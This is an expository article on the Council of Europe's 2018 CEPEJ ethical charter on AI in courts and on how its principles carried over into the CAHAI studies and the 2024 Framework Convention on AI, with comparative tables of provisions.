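# The CEPEJ Charter in Council of Europe AI policy, from CAHAI to the Framework Convention

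## The CEPEJ and its 2018 Charter on AI in courts

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is the part of the Council of Europe that evaluates and advises court systems. In December 2018 it adopted five principles for the use of artificial intelligence in courts, and two months later it published the full text in print as the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019) ("the Charter"). The Charter is not binding. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI, which binds the states that ratify it and applies well beyond the courts. Understanding how the Charter bears on the treaty requires knowing how the Council of Europe makes its rules and what the CEPEJ is allowed to do.

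### How the Council of Europe makes rules

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. It now has 46 member states. It had 47 when the CEPEJ adopted the Charter, but Russia's membership ended on 16 March 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Russian Federation* page. All members have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, and people in those countries can ultimately appeal to the European Court of Human Rights.

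Governments steer the organisation through the Committee of Ministers, where their foreign ministers or permanent representatives sit. Under the organisation's founding statute (Council of Europe, 1949), the committee can conclude treaties, called conventions, and address recommendations to governments.

A Council of Europe treaty takes years to make. The proposal may come from the Committee of Ministers, the Parliamentary Assembly (made up of members of national parliaments), a conference of ministers or a committee of government specialists. According to the Council of Europe's *Conventions and treaties where do they come from?*, the Committee of Ministers approves the project, a steering or expert committee writes the draft, the Assembly gives an opinion, and adoption requires a two-thirds majority. States then sign the treaty, which usually only announces an intention to join, and later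 ratify it, which creates the obligation. Neither step has a deadline. Most treaties come with an explanatory report in which the drafters explain what they meant by each article.

Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), each member state's government names a representative to the drafting committees. The Committee of Ministers approves each committee's terms of reference, which last no longer than one budget cycle. Steering committees cover a whole policy field, while ad hoc committees take on a narrower task. Other Council of Europe bodies that do related work, such as the CEPEJ, may take part in the committees' work, including treaty negotiations, but cannot vote.

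Soft law is quicker than a treaty because a recommendation needs no ratification and applies to all member states at once. But it is only advice, using "should" where a treaty has "shall", and governments have wide latitude in how they follow it. In *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century*, Polakiewicz, the Council of Europe's legal adviser, counted close to a thousand recommendations from the Committee of Ministers in some seventy years. He thought the form well suited to new technologies, where neither the problem nor the right remedy is yet clear. Recommendations sometimes also have what he called a "piloting role" for later treaties. They preceded both the 1997 convention on biomedicine and the 2001 convention on cybercrime, and he saw AI going the same way.

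### A commission of court specialists

The Committee of Ministers created the CEPEJ on 18 September 2002 through *Resolution Res(2002)12 establishing the European Commission for the efficiency of justice* (Council of Europe, 2002), which includes the commission's statute. Oberto, who heads the CEPEJ's working group on the length of court proceedings, traces the initiative in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities* (2024) to a meeting of European justice ministers in London two years earlier. The CEPEJ's job is to compare court systems using common statistics, identify where they work badly, propose improvements and help states that ask. It may do all of this on its own initiative, except help individual states.

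If the CEPEJ thinks a subject calls for a treaty, it may suggest one to a steering committee, which then decides whether to draft it. Under its statute, the CEPEJ also "shall not be a supervisory or monitoring body".

Each member state appoints to the CEPEJ one expert with a thorough knowledge of how courts run. The CEPEJ's *Abridged report* (2018) lists the participants in the meeting that adopted the Charter. Cyprus and Latvia sent supreme court judges, Luxembourg a deputy state prosecutor, and Ireland a manager from its courts service. Slovenia's member was Gregor Strojin, state secretary at the justice ministry. Georg Stawa, a department head at the Austrian justice ministry, presided. Bar associations, bailiffs, court clerks, the World Bank and the OECD had observers at the meeting.

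The CEPEJ does not seem to have published its reasons for writing the Council of Europe's first text on AI in courts, but the circumstances suggest why it did so rather than a committee on human rights or digital technology. Its statute probably explains much of this. The Committee of Ministers had included the use of information technology among the CEPEJ's founding principles, as a way to speed up proceedings and ease access to justice. The CEPEJ had already issued guidelines on "cyberjustice", the use of digital technology in courts, and could take up a new subject without a government's request. Other Council of Europe experts had published a general study of algorithms and human rights, which the Charter cites, but the CEPEJ described a problem specific to courts. Companies were selling "predictive justice" software, meant to forecast rulings from past decisions, mostly to insurers and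 lawyers, and were pressing public authorities to adopt it too. Two French appeal courts, in Douai and Rennes, had tried such a program for three months in 2017, though judges in the member states did not yet seem to use these tools daily.

### Who wrote the Charter, and for whom

The commission's working group on the quality of justice prepared the Charter, according to the CEPEJ's *Cyberjustice and AI* page. João Arsénio de Oliveira, an official at the Portuguese justice ministry, chaired the group. The plenary adopted the Charter at its meeting of 3–4 December 2018. The decision was unanimous, according to *Adoption of a European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018) from the UIHJ, the international union of bailiffs. The UIHJ had followed the drafting as an observer and joined the working group's meeting in Riga that September. The Council of Europe announced the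 Charter as the first European text on the ethics of AI in judicial systems.

The principles are backed by a study of almost fifty pages, which the CEPEJ printed as the Charter's first appendix. Its main authors had direct experience of predictive software. Xavier Ronsin presided over the appeal court in Rennes, one of the two courts that had run the French trial of such software. Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, had co-written a 2016 paper on predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from a sample of 584 decisions. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a French judge and data protection specialist, also contributed. The authors wanted public debate and testing before any wide use, and they had little faith in legislation alone. They wrote that merely adopting a legal framework for AI "seems vain" when digital technology crosses borders so easily, which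 is an odd remark if the Charter is a forerunner of the Framework Convention, itself a treaty. They preferred to rely on "cyberethics", with independent experts to check the tools and training for everyone involved.

The Charter addresses the public bodies and private companies that design or deploy AI tools for processing judicial decisions and data, and the officials who legislate on, audit or use such tools. In a presentation note of 4 December, the CEPEJ (2018) added legal professionals to this audience and specified that the private companies were legal technology start-ups. The CEPEJ held that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of justice and that states should encourage it, but with much greater caution in criminal cases than in civil, commercial or administrative ones.

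### The five principles

The Charter's first principle is respect for fundamental rights. Designers and users of AI tools must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights and Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data. When a tool helps settle a dispute, assists a judge or guides the public, it must not undermine access to a judge, the independence of judges or the right to a fair trial. The CEPEJ preferred to have these protections built in from the start, so that the program's designers make the ethical choices instead of leaving them to users.

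Article 6 of the Convention, reprinted in a Council of Europe (2006) handbook, sets out the right to a fair trial. It entitles everyone who faces a criminal charge, or whose civil rights are in dispute, to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, within a reasonable time. The Charter names equality of arms as one component of this right. The leading definition comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands*, in which a company had to prove an oral agreement with its bank, made at a meeting of only two people. The judges held that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case and its evidence without a substantial disadvantage against the other. Software could create such a disadvantage if an insurer had a program that estimated a claim's chances of success while the injured person had none, or if a judge relied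 on a score that one party could not contest.

Non-discrimination is a separate principle because software that sorts people into groups can reveal existing discrimination and then repeat it. The CEPEJ asked for particular care with sensitive data, in which it included socio-economic background alongside ethnic origin, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Those responsible must correct the discrimination they find, or at least limit it. They must also avoid "deterministic" uses, which treat a person's future as settled by the group they belong to. The CEPEJ also encouraged the use of machine learning to fight discrimination.

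The Charter's section on quality and security covers how the tools are made. Court decisions used to train a machine-learning system should come from certified sources, and nobody should alter them before the system has learned from them. The process must be traceable, so that any change to a decision's content or meaning can be detected. (The English text calls such data "intangible", apparently a literal translation of a French word for something that must not be touched.) Designers should work in mixed teams with judges, prosecutors, lawyers and social scientists, and the finished models should run in secure environments.

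The Charter's principle of transparency, impartiality and fairness can conflict with trade secrets. For tools that may have legal consequences or significantly affect people's lives, the CEPEJ wanted to balance the maker's intellectual property against public scrutiny. Makers could be fully open about the technology and publish their source code. Where trade secrets prevent this, they could explain in plain language what the tool does, how well it performs and how often it may err. Independent experts could audit or certify tools, and public authorities could grant certificates and review them regularly. The Charter only suggests these measures, although they would give outsiders more power over makers than anything else in it.

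The principle "under user control" has firmer wording and covers both legal professionals and litigants. Judges and other professionals should always be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from it because of the specifics of the case. Litigants "must" be told in clear language whether a proposed solution is binding, what the alternatives are, and that they have a right to legal advice and to a court. They must also be told if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and may object, so that a court within the meaning of Article 6 hears them directly. This is the closest the Charter comes to an individual right, although no one can invoke it because the Charter is not law.

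### Sorting the uses of AI

A second appendix applies the principles to actual products, which it sorts into four classes. The "uses to be encouraged" include better search of case law, with tools that link judgments to statutes, constitutions and legal scholarship. Compensation scales for civil disputes are among the possible uses that require "considerable methodological precautions". Average awards may differ between two regions because of differences between the regions rather than the judges, so the averages are meaningful only if they come from a relevant sample.

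The CEPEJ said that predicting court decisions needed further scientific study. It reasoned that counting groups of words shows how often they occur but not why a court decided as it did, and that a model has to be rebuilt when the law changes. It also noted that the model in the London study had performed better on the facts of cases than on the legal analysis. The CEPEJ expressed the "most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal matters, giving COMPAS in the United States and HART in Britain as examples. Drawing on criticism by campaign groups and the news organisation ProPublica, it wrote that such systems had disadvantaged African-American defendants and unfairly lengthened their sentences. The appendix nevertheless does not ban any class of software outright. It comes closest when it says that supplying judges with the mass of their colleagues' rulings, in order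 to tie them to the majority, "should be rejected".

The Charter's glossary defines AI as a set of scientific methods, theories and techniques that aim "to reproduce, by a machine, the cognitive abilities of human beings". The CEPEJ added that the tools it was considering all used machine learning and were "weak" AI, good only within the field of their training. The definition describes a branch of science more than a product. That does little harm in a statement of ethics, but the definition would be less helpful to a lawyer who had to decide whether a given program fell under a legal duty.

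### Legal force

The Charter binds no state, court or company, and no body enforces it. Oberto classes it as soft law, in contrast with the "hard law" of the 2024 treaty. It also has less formal weight than a recommendation, which is another form of soft law. According to Polakiewicz, recommendations have authority because governments adopt them together in the Committee of Ministers. The CEPEJ adopted the Charter alone, and the printed edition has a disclaimer that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect the official policy of the Council of Europe.

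Compliance with the Charter is voluntary. The CEPEJ thought it "desirable" that those who make and use the tools regularly review their own practice, explain any shortcomings and plan how to correct them. Independent authorities "could" periodically check how far everyone had adopted the principles, but the Charter sets up no such authority, and the CEPEJ's statute kept it from supervising anyone itself. Developers can use a one-page checklist to rate their product against each principle, but the CEPEJ called the result "purely informative", not a certification. It adopted a much fuller Assessment Tool only in 2023.

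Unlike the Charter, the conventions behind its first principle are legally binding. A litigant who is denied a fair hearing because of a court's software can complain under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights whether or not the Charter exists. For requests that go further than the conventions, such as certified sources or mixed design teams, the CEPEJ could rely only on persuasion.

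At its December 2018 meeting, the CEPEJ decided to forward the Charter to the Committee of Ministers, asking the Committee to take note of it and to encourage member states to apply its principles. It also sent the text to other relevant Council of Europe committees for use "when appropriate". In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether AI needed its own legal framework.

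## The Charter in the work of the Ad hoc Committee on AI, 2019–2021

In February 2019, two months after the CEPEJ adopted the Charter, the Council of Europe and Finland, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, held a conference in Helsinki on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers created CAHAI on 11 September 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2021), the ministers asked it to consult widely and examine the feasibility and possible content of a legal framework for the design, development and application of AI, based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Courts were only a small part of this subject, but CAHAI undertook to take account of the work of other Council of Europe bodies, which on courts meant mainly the work of the CEPEJ.

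CAHAI cited the Charter in five places in the Feasibility Study, which it finished in December 2020. A year later it set out what a treaty should contain in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* ("the Possible Elements"), which does not cite the Charter.

### Who connected the two bodies

The clearest personal link between the Charter and CAHAI is the committee's chair, Gregor Strojin. He had been Slovenia's member at the CEPEJ meeting that adopted the Charter, and by October 2020 he was an adviser to the president of Slovenia's supreme court. According to the Council of Europe's record of CAHAI's second plenary session, the vice-chair presided for a day while Strojin presented a progress report to the ministers' group on legal co-operation.

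A smaller Policy Development Group was responsible for the Feasibility Study. According to the Council of Europe's report of the group's first meeting, each sub-group was to prepare a first draft of a chapter by 15–16 October 2020. The report of the October meeting lists no CEPEJ representative among the participants. It does list other Council of Europe bodies, including the committee on democracy and governance, the Gender Equality Commission and the youth council, as well as Facebook, Telefónica and the International Bar Association. The minutes do not record any mention of the Charter. However, this was a single meeting, and the CEPEJ may have contributed in plenary sessions or in writing.

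CAHAI's staff may also have brought the Charter into its work. The same list names Clementina Barbaro as co-secretary and Yannick Meneceur as policy adviser. At the October meeting, the secretariat presented the chapters on the definition of AI and on the Council of Europe's existing work, which contain two of the five references to the Charter. Staff who had worked on the Charter would have been well placed to add those references, but the list gives only people's posts in CAHAI, not their earlier work.

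### A shared definition that CAHAI set aside

CAHAI opened the Feasibility Study's discussion of definitions with an unattributed description of AI almost identical to the one in the Charter's glossary. It noted that three Council of Europe bodies used a "relatively similar generic definition": the CEPEJ, the Commissioner for Human Rights and the committee for Convention 108, the data protection treaty. The Charter is the oldest of the three texts, but the data protection committee's guidelines came only one month after it and the Commissioner's recommendation five months after it. CAHAI did not say whether one body had copied another.

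For a treaty, CAHAI wanted a simplified, technologically neutral definition instead of this one. It would cover any practice in which AI systems, or automated decision-making more generally, could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. CAHAI also preferred the term "AI systems" to "AI", partly to avoid making the technology sound human. This was a better starting point for a legal text than the description of a science. A few members of CAHAI still thought the study too vague on this point. The committee suggested that its legal working group take up the question, and that the public consultation planned for 2021 might cover it too.

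### The risks to courts

CAHAI relied on the Charter more heavily when it described how AI could affect the rule of law. It cited a paragraph of the Charter to warn that AI could harm the traditional process of applying the law to a case if judges come to be guided by statistical trends in past judgments.

In another footnote CAHAI summarised the uses that worried the CEPEJ: software that anticipates decisions in civil, commercial and administrative cases, risk scores in criminal cases, and out-of-court dispute resolution without proper safeguards. It also repeated the CEPEJ's concerns about a "performative effect", in which a forecast comes true because judges follow it, and about judges handing responsibility to a program. CAHAI concluded that such uses could "pose a challenge" to the right to a fair trial, including an independent judiciary, access to a lawyer and equality of arms. The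 Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), dated 11 November, had said a little more strongly that AI could have "a negative impact on key elements" of that right.

CAHAI also drew on sources other than the Charter on these matters. Like the CEPEJ, it used the American risk-scoring program COMPAS as an example of what can go wrong, but it cited a 2018 study by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on the program's accuracy and fairness. It also cited a 2020 study suggesting that AI, used more responsibly, can improve predictions of reoffending. Neither reference was in the November draft, so CAHAI apparently looked for scientific evidence on both sides at a late stage.

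### Other work on justice

CAHAI's survey of existing Council of Europe work gave the justice sector one paragraph, which listed the Charter's five principles and mentioned that the CEPEJ was looking into certification for court software. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* records that the CEPEJ's working group discussed a draft study of such certification on 24 September 2020, three weeks before CAHAI's drafters met.

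Like the CEPEJ, two committees of government representatives were working on justice. The European Committee on Legal Co-operation (CDCJ), which deals mainly with civil and administrative law, was preparing guidelines to keep what the study calls "these mechanisms" compatible with the rights to a fair trial and to an effective remedy. The study does not explain the phrase, which probably refers to online dispute resolution. The European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC) was studying AI and criminal law, and might propose its own legal instrument. The CDPC's work could lead more directly to binding law, since the CEPEJ can only suggest a treaty to a steering committee.

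### From advice to proposed duties

The Charter most influenced the chapter of the Feasibility Study that lists what a legal framework could contain. CAHAI organised this chapter under nine principles, each with rights for individuals and obligations for states. The section on the ninth, the rule of law, opens with a nearly verbatim statement, credited to the Charter by name, of what the Charter's first principle says about access to a judge and the right to a fair trial.

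CAHAI went on to explain that this requires equality of arms, a chance for each side to answer the other's case, and judges who remain independent and impartial. It credited the CEPEJ with stressing the "quality and security" of judicial decisions and data and the "transparency, impartiality and fairness" of the methods used to process them, which are the names of two of the Charter's principles. Outsiders should also be able to understand those methods and, where appropriate, audit them.

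CAHAI then turned these points into proposed obligations. States "must ensure" that AI in courts and law enforcement meets the essential requirements of a fair trial. They should have due regard to the quality and security of judicial data and to the transparency and fairness of its processing, and should introduce safeguards, including the possibility of external audits. The CEPEJ had only been able to recommend such measures to public authorities and software makers, whereas CAHAI, a committee of governments, was considering them as duties of states under a possible treaty. This is the best-documented case of the Charter influencing CAHAI, because the study names the Charter and repeats its language.

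Other items on the list resemble the Charter, but CAHAI did not credit it for them. Individuals would have the right to receive legal assistance, to understand and challenge a decision informed by AI, and to have a person review it. The CEPEJ had asked for similar protections under its principle of user control. The right to human review is at least as likely to have come from data protection law. The modernised Convention 108 already gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered. CAHAI discussed that right and its gaps elsewhere in the study.

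CAHAI went further than the Charter on evidence. It wrote that people who claim an AI system has harmed them must have access to the relevant information held by the defendant or a third party. So must the parties to a case in which a judge has used AI. Where relevant, this information could include the data used to train and test the system, an understandable account of how it reached its result, and details of how people interpreted and acted on that result. Courts would have to weigh access against intellectual property and national security. CAHAI added that people who claim harm from an AI system should not face a higher standard of proof than other claimants.

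The draft of 11 November already had all five references to the Charter in nearly their final wording, and most of the obligations. In October the drafting group had asked for a fuller treatment of AI's impact on the rule of law and democracy, which may explain some of the material on courts. The main addition for courts after 11 November was a duty to ensure that AI does not interfere with judges' decision-making power or independence, and that "any judicial decision is submitted to human oversight". Taken literally, this would cover judgments that involve no AI, though CAHAI presumably meant those that do. The idea fits the Charter's principle of user control, but it could just as well have come from a government worried about its judges.

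### Where the general principles came from

CAHAI did not credit the Charter for the other eight principles in the chapter. It stated in a footnote that it derived its principles from a report by two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, and from its own discussions. Ienca and Vayena had reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI, mainly from Europe, North America and Asia. The Charter may have been one of the 116.

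Ienca and Vayena's review found that ethics guidelines around the world converge on a few generic principles, most commonly transparency, so any two texts on AI ethics from this period are likely to overlap. The Charter and the Feasibility Study both call for non-discrimination, transparency and human control, but the latter would probably have done so even if the CEPEJ had never taken up the subject. On discrimination, for example, CAHAI drew on a study by the law scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius for the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission.

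According to the same review, the guidelines no longer agree once they turn to practical measures. It was unclear, for example, whether transparency meant that developers should publish their source code, open their training data to inspection or do something else. The Charter has the same problem, since it suggests several measures without requiring any.

### Why CAHAI wanted a treaty

CAHAI valued soft law but did not think it was enough. It cited the Charter, together with the 2019 data protection guidelines, as an example of "non-binding rules to contextualise the principles embedded in existing instruments". The next paragraph of the Feasibility Study notes that putting such rules into practice depends entirely on the goodwill of those involved. The companies that sell AI and the people it may harm often have different interests, so self-regulation can become a way to avoid binding rules.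 Voluntary approaches also lack effective means of enforcement. CAHAI pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people's rights, and that they cannot meet this obligation by leaving matters to industry.

Much of this criticism targeted companies' own codes of ethics. The Charter differs from these codes because a public body wrote it and based it on human rights treaties. But software makers can ignore it just as freely, and the CEPEJ's one-page checklist for developers is a form of self-assessment, so the argument about enforcement also applies to the Charter.

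CAHAI also argued that existing rights cover AI only in general terms, and that a treaty could make them more specific. For example, it could state that the right to a fair trial includes a right to examine and challenge any evidence based on an AI system. Without such a rule, some judges might read that right into Article 6 and others might not, so people's protection would depend on the court. This is a stronger case for a treaty than the complaint about goodwill, because it holds even if everyone means well.

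The Charter expresses doubt that a legal framework alone could achieve much when digital technology crosses borders so easily. CAHAI drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It wanted common international rules because AI systems cross borders, and such rules would also help companies trade and create trust between countries.

At the October meeting, certain members objected to mentioning a binding response in the opening chapter and wanted all options left open. Others replied that the study had to give CAHAI clear guidance, which a list of options would not do. Some delegates defended soft law as a guide for national legislators. In the study, CAHAI conceded that a detailed convention might be premature, that too rigid a text could put governments off, and that nobody can make a state ratify a treaty, even one it has voted for.

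But the direction was fairly clear by then. In September 2020 the ministers had approved a progress report that, according to the Council of Europe's *Publication of the first progress report of the Ad hoc Committee*, set out a roadmap towards a legal instrument. A week after the October meeting, the Parliamentary Assembly recommended a binding instrument, possibly a convention, covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. The pressure for a treaty came from several sources, and there is no sign that the Charter contributed significantly to it.

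### One general treaty, with separate rules for each field

In October, the drafting group agreed on a binding "mother convention or framework convention", with soft-law instruments wherever people needed more guidance. CAHAI kept this plan in the Feasibility Study but allowed for some of the additional instruments to be binding too.

The treaty would be horizontal and lay down common principles for AI in every field. Sectoral instruments would then work out the details for a single field, such as justice. One reason for a horizontal treaty was that developers can often adapt a system built for one sector to another, and purely sectoral rules would not cover some of these adapted systems. The sectoral texts would be easier to revise as the technology changed. A framework convention would suit this division because it typically sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom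 in how to apply them. But individuals usually cannot rely on such a treaty directly in court and need their own parliament to legislate first.

Under this plan, the Charter could remain useful without becoming part of the treaty. CAHAI said that the Council of Europe's sectoral work fed into its own, and it expected the treaty to encourage more sectoral work in turn. It also suggested that the treaty "could include explicit references" to existing or future instruments in particular fields. The drafters could then have mentioned the Charter, giving a non-binding text some additional standing.

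### Courts in the Possible Elements

CAHAI held its public consultation in the spring of 2021. During planning, delegates had stressed that it should reach ordinary citizens as well as universities and companies, and someone had proposed using radio and television. Two working groups then drafted the Possible Elements, taking the results into account, and CAHAI adopted the paper at its last plenary of the year, which ended on 2 December.

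The paper is much shorter than the Feasibility Study and almost entirely about the content of a general treaty. CAHAI now asked for a definition of an "artificial intelligence system" compatible with those in other relevant instruments, and did not return to the Charter's generic description of AI.

CAHAI's recommendations mention courts directly only twice. CAHAI recommended that the treaty's rules for the public sector concentrate on law enforcement, the administration of justice and public administration. Later, in its advice on assessing the impact of AI systems, it noted that interference with a fair trial also harms the rule of law, and that assessors could consider the effects on judicial impartiality and independence. Most of the Feasibility Study's proposals for courts either became general rules or were dropped.

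| Proposed for courts in the Feasibility Study | Counterpart in the Possible Elements |
|---|---|
| A right to understand and challenge an AI-informed decision and have a person review it | A right to human review of such decisions throughout the public sector, with exceptions |
| Meaningful information about the role of AI in the proceedings | The same for the public sector as a whole, with exceptions |
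| An effective remedy | The same for all AI-informed decisions that affect legal rights or other significant interests |
| No interference with judges' decision-making power; human oversight of judicial decisions | Human oversight of AI systems in general |
| Quality and security of judicial decisions and data | Rules on the accuracy, integrity and security of data in general |
| Understandable processing methods and external audits | Transparency, explainability and auditability in general |
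| Access to evidence about the system; no higher standard of proof | None |

Individual rights remained largely intact, and CAHAI even made human review "mandatory", subject to exceptions. But the two items that CAHAI had explicitly taken from the CEPEJ, on judicial data and the methods for processing it, remained only as requirements for AI in general, and nothing in the Possible Elements links them to courts.

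The paper's omission of the Charter probably does not mean that CAHAI had changed its mind about it. CAHAI assumed that the treaty "should be general in nature", and for the same reason it left the particular problems of health care, education and social benefits to sectoral instruments. It did not single out the CEPEJ either, since apart from the Feasibility Study, the only Council of Europe texts the paper names are treaties, such as Convention 108 and the conventions on cybercrime and biomedicine. But the paper also omits the earlier suggestion that the treaty might refer to sectoral instruments. CAHAI repeated that particular fields might need more detailed guidance, binding or not, without mentioning that courts already had some.

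## The Committee on AI and the Framework Convention, 2022–2026

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded CAHAI in 2022 and negotiated the treaty that CAHAI had outlined. Neither the treaty nor its explanatory report mentions the CEPEJ or the Charter, but the treaty covers many of the same topics, usually in broader terms and with far less detail about courts.

### The mandate and the negotiators

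According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the Committee of Ministers took note of the Possible Elements and asked CAI to draft a framework convention based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention was also to be "conducive to innovation" and "of a transversal character", meaning it would apply to every field, so CAI had no mandate to write special rules for courts.

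The ministers opened the talks to states outside the Council of Europe, and eleven took part as observers: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU, and its delegation included staff from the EU's fundamental rights agency and its data protection supervisor. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers, as did the OECD, UNESCO and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

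"Relevant Council of Europe bodies and committees" also participated, but the explanatory report does not name them. The CEPEJ may have been one of them, since it was entitled to join such talks without a vote.

Because so many states from outside the Council of Europe took part, the treaty was probably affected in what it could include about courts. The CEPEJ had based the Charter on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all Council of Europe members but not the United States, Canada or Japan. A treaty for all of them could not simply refer to Article 6 of the Convention. CAI instead referred to "applicable" international and domestic law, meaning each state's existing obligations. Neither the treaty nor the explanatory report contains the phrases "fair trial" or "equality of arms".

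CAI finished its second reading in late 2023, and the Council of Europe (2023) published the resulting draft on 18 December as the basis for a third and final reading. On 20 March 2024 the ministers' deputies agreed to send the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly for its opinion, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The explanatory report was not yet available. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

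### What the drafters did cite

The drafters said they had taken into account the Council of Europe's 2019 ministerial declaration on manipulation by algorithms, its 2020 recommendation on algorithms and human rights, and a set of Parliamentary Assembly texts on AI. They also listed the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, the G7's 2023 principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the EU's AI Act.

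One of the Assembly texts concerns algorithms in policing and criminal justice, so CAI considered work on the justice sector. The Charter's absence may have more to do with its status than its subject. Governments, parliamentarians or the EU had adopted everything on the list, whereas the Charter came from a commission of experts. The list also omits the data protection committee's 2019 guidelines on AI, which CAHAI had cited together with the Charter.

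The negotiators could have absorbed some of the Charter through the Feasibility Study, so the omission does not prove that they ignored it. But any evidence that the Charter influenced a particular article would have to come from outside the treaty and its commentary.

CAHAI had also suggested that the treaty might refer to instruments for particular fields. An earlier draft of the preamble mentioned "further binding or non-binding instruments" on AI "in specific sectors". The final version mentions only "further instruments to address specific issues". A new text on courts would still fit this wording, but the treaty gives no standing to the existing CEPEJ Charter.

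### The provisions that bear on courts

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. CAI took the definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. The treaty's definition is precise enough to help decide whether a given program falls under a legal duty, unlike the one in the Charter's glossary. It also covers text generators, which hardly featured in the Charter's 2018 discussion of case-law search and prediction.

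Article 5 comes closest to a rule about courts. Each state must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. This wording is softer than that of Article 4, which requires states to "ensure" that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations. Article 5 therefore seems to require states to make an effort rather than achieve a result.

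"Undermine" is ambiguous too. It would cover a government that used software to manipulate judges, but may not cover a well-meant program that gradually draws judges towards the majority view, which was one of the CEPEJ's main worries. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe does mention AI's potential to influence court rulings, but in a passage mostly about disinformation, surveillance and malicious actors.

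Articles 7 to 13 set out the general principles:

- Article 7: respect for human dignity and individual autonomy.
- Article 8: adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk.
- Article 9: accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- Article 10: equality and non-discrimination, including measures to overcome existing inequalities.
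- Article 11: protection of privacy and personal data.
- Article 12: measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs.
- Article 13: controlled environments for developing and testing AI under official supervision.

None of these articles mentions courts, but some of the commentary on them concerns the justice sector. The drafters listed criminal justice among the fields where it is "particularly crucial" to explain a system's output, and suggested that an explanation could be a list of the factors the system uses. They also named judicial independence as one of the interests that states must balance against transparency. A court might cite judicial independence to keep private how its judges use a program, which would make it harder for the parties to contest the result.

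Article 13 could apply to trials like France's 2017 trial of predictive software, but states are only "called upon" to make them possible.

Articles 14 and 15 concern people affected by AI. When a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards under existing law and, where the context calls for it, notice to people that they are dealing with a machine.

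These articles partly restore what CAHAI had proposed on access to evidence and then left out of the Possible Elements. CAHAI had also wanted human review to be mandatory in the public sector, with exceptions, but the treaty does not mention it. The drafters gave it only as an example of a safeguard in the explanatory report, which they said was not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

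Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This work continues throughout a system's life and includes monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's general method for such assessments. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they regard as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state decides which uses are incompatible, so the treaty, like the Charter, bans no class of court software.

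The treaty goes well beyond the Charter on supervision, which the CEPEJ had left optional. Article 26 requires each state to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. States must also report to a conference of the treaty's parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. But individuals cannot complain to an international body under the treaty.

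### The Charter's principles and their counterparts

| Charter principle | Nearest treaty provision | How the treaty differs | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for fundamental rights | Articles 4 and 5 | Binding and broader, since it covers every field; silent on the right to a fair trial by name | Existing human rights treaties; the Feasibility Study |
| Non-discrimination | Article 10 | Broader: includes gender equality and action against existing inequalities; silent on "deterministic" uses | Existing equality law; OECD principles; the Feasibility Study |
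| Quality and security | Article 12 | Weaker: requirements on quality and security are optional; silent on certified sources, unaltered judgments and mixed design teams | OECD principles; the Possible Elements |
| Transparency, impartiality and fairness | Articles 8 and 14 | Binding, but the state chooses the means; silent on the impartiality of court software | OECD principles; the Feasibility Study |
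| Under user control | Articles 7, 8, 14 and 15 | Stronger on information and complaints; silent on a judge's freedom to depart from a result and a litigant's right to object | Convention 108; the Feasibility Study |

The closest match in wording is between the Charter's principle of "quality and security" and Article 12, which mentions "adequate quality and security". CAHAI had credited the same phrase to the CEPEJ in the Feasibility Study, so it could plausibly have reached the treaty from the Charter. But the two texts use the words differently. The CEPEJ was concerned with where the judgments used as data came from and whether anyone had altered them before a system learned from them. The treaty's drafters explained Article 12 in terms of technical standards, cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness. These concerns are common to any field, and the OECD's principles also cover them.

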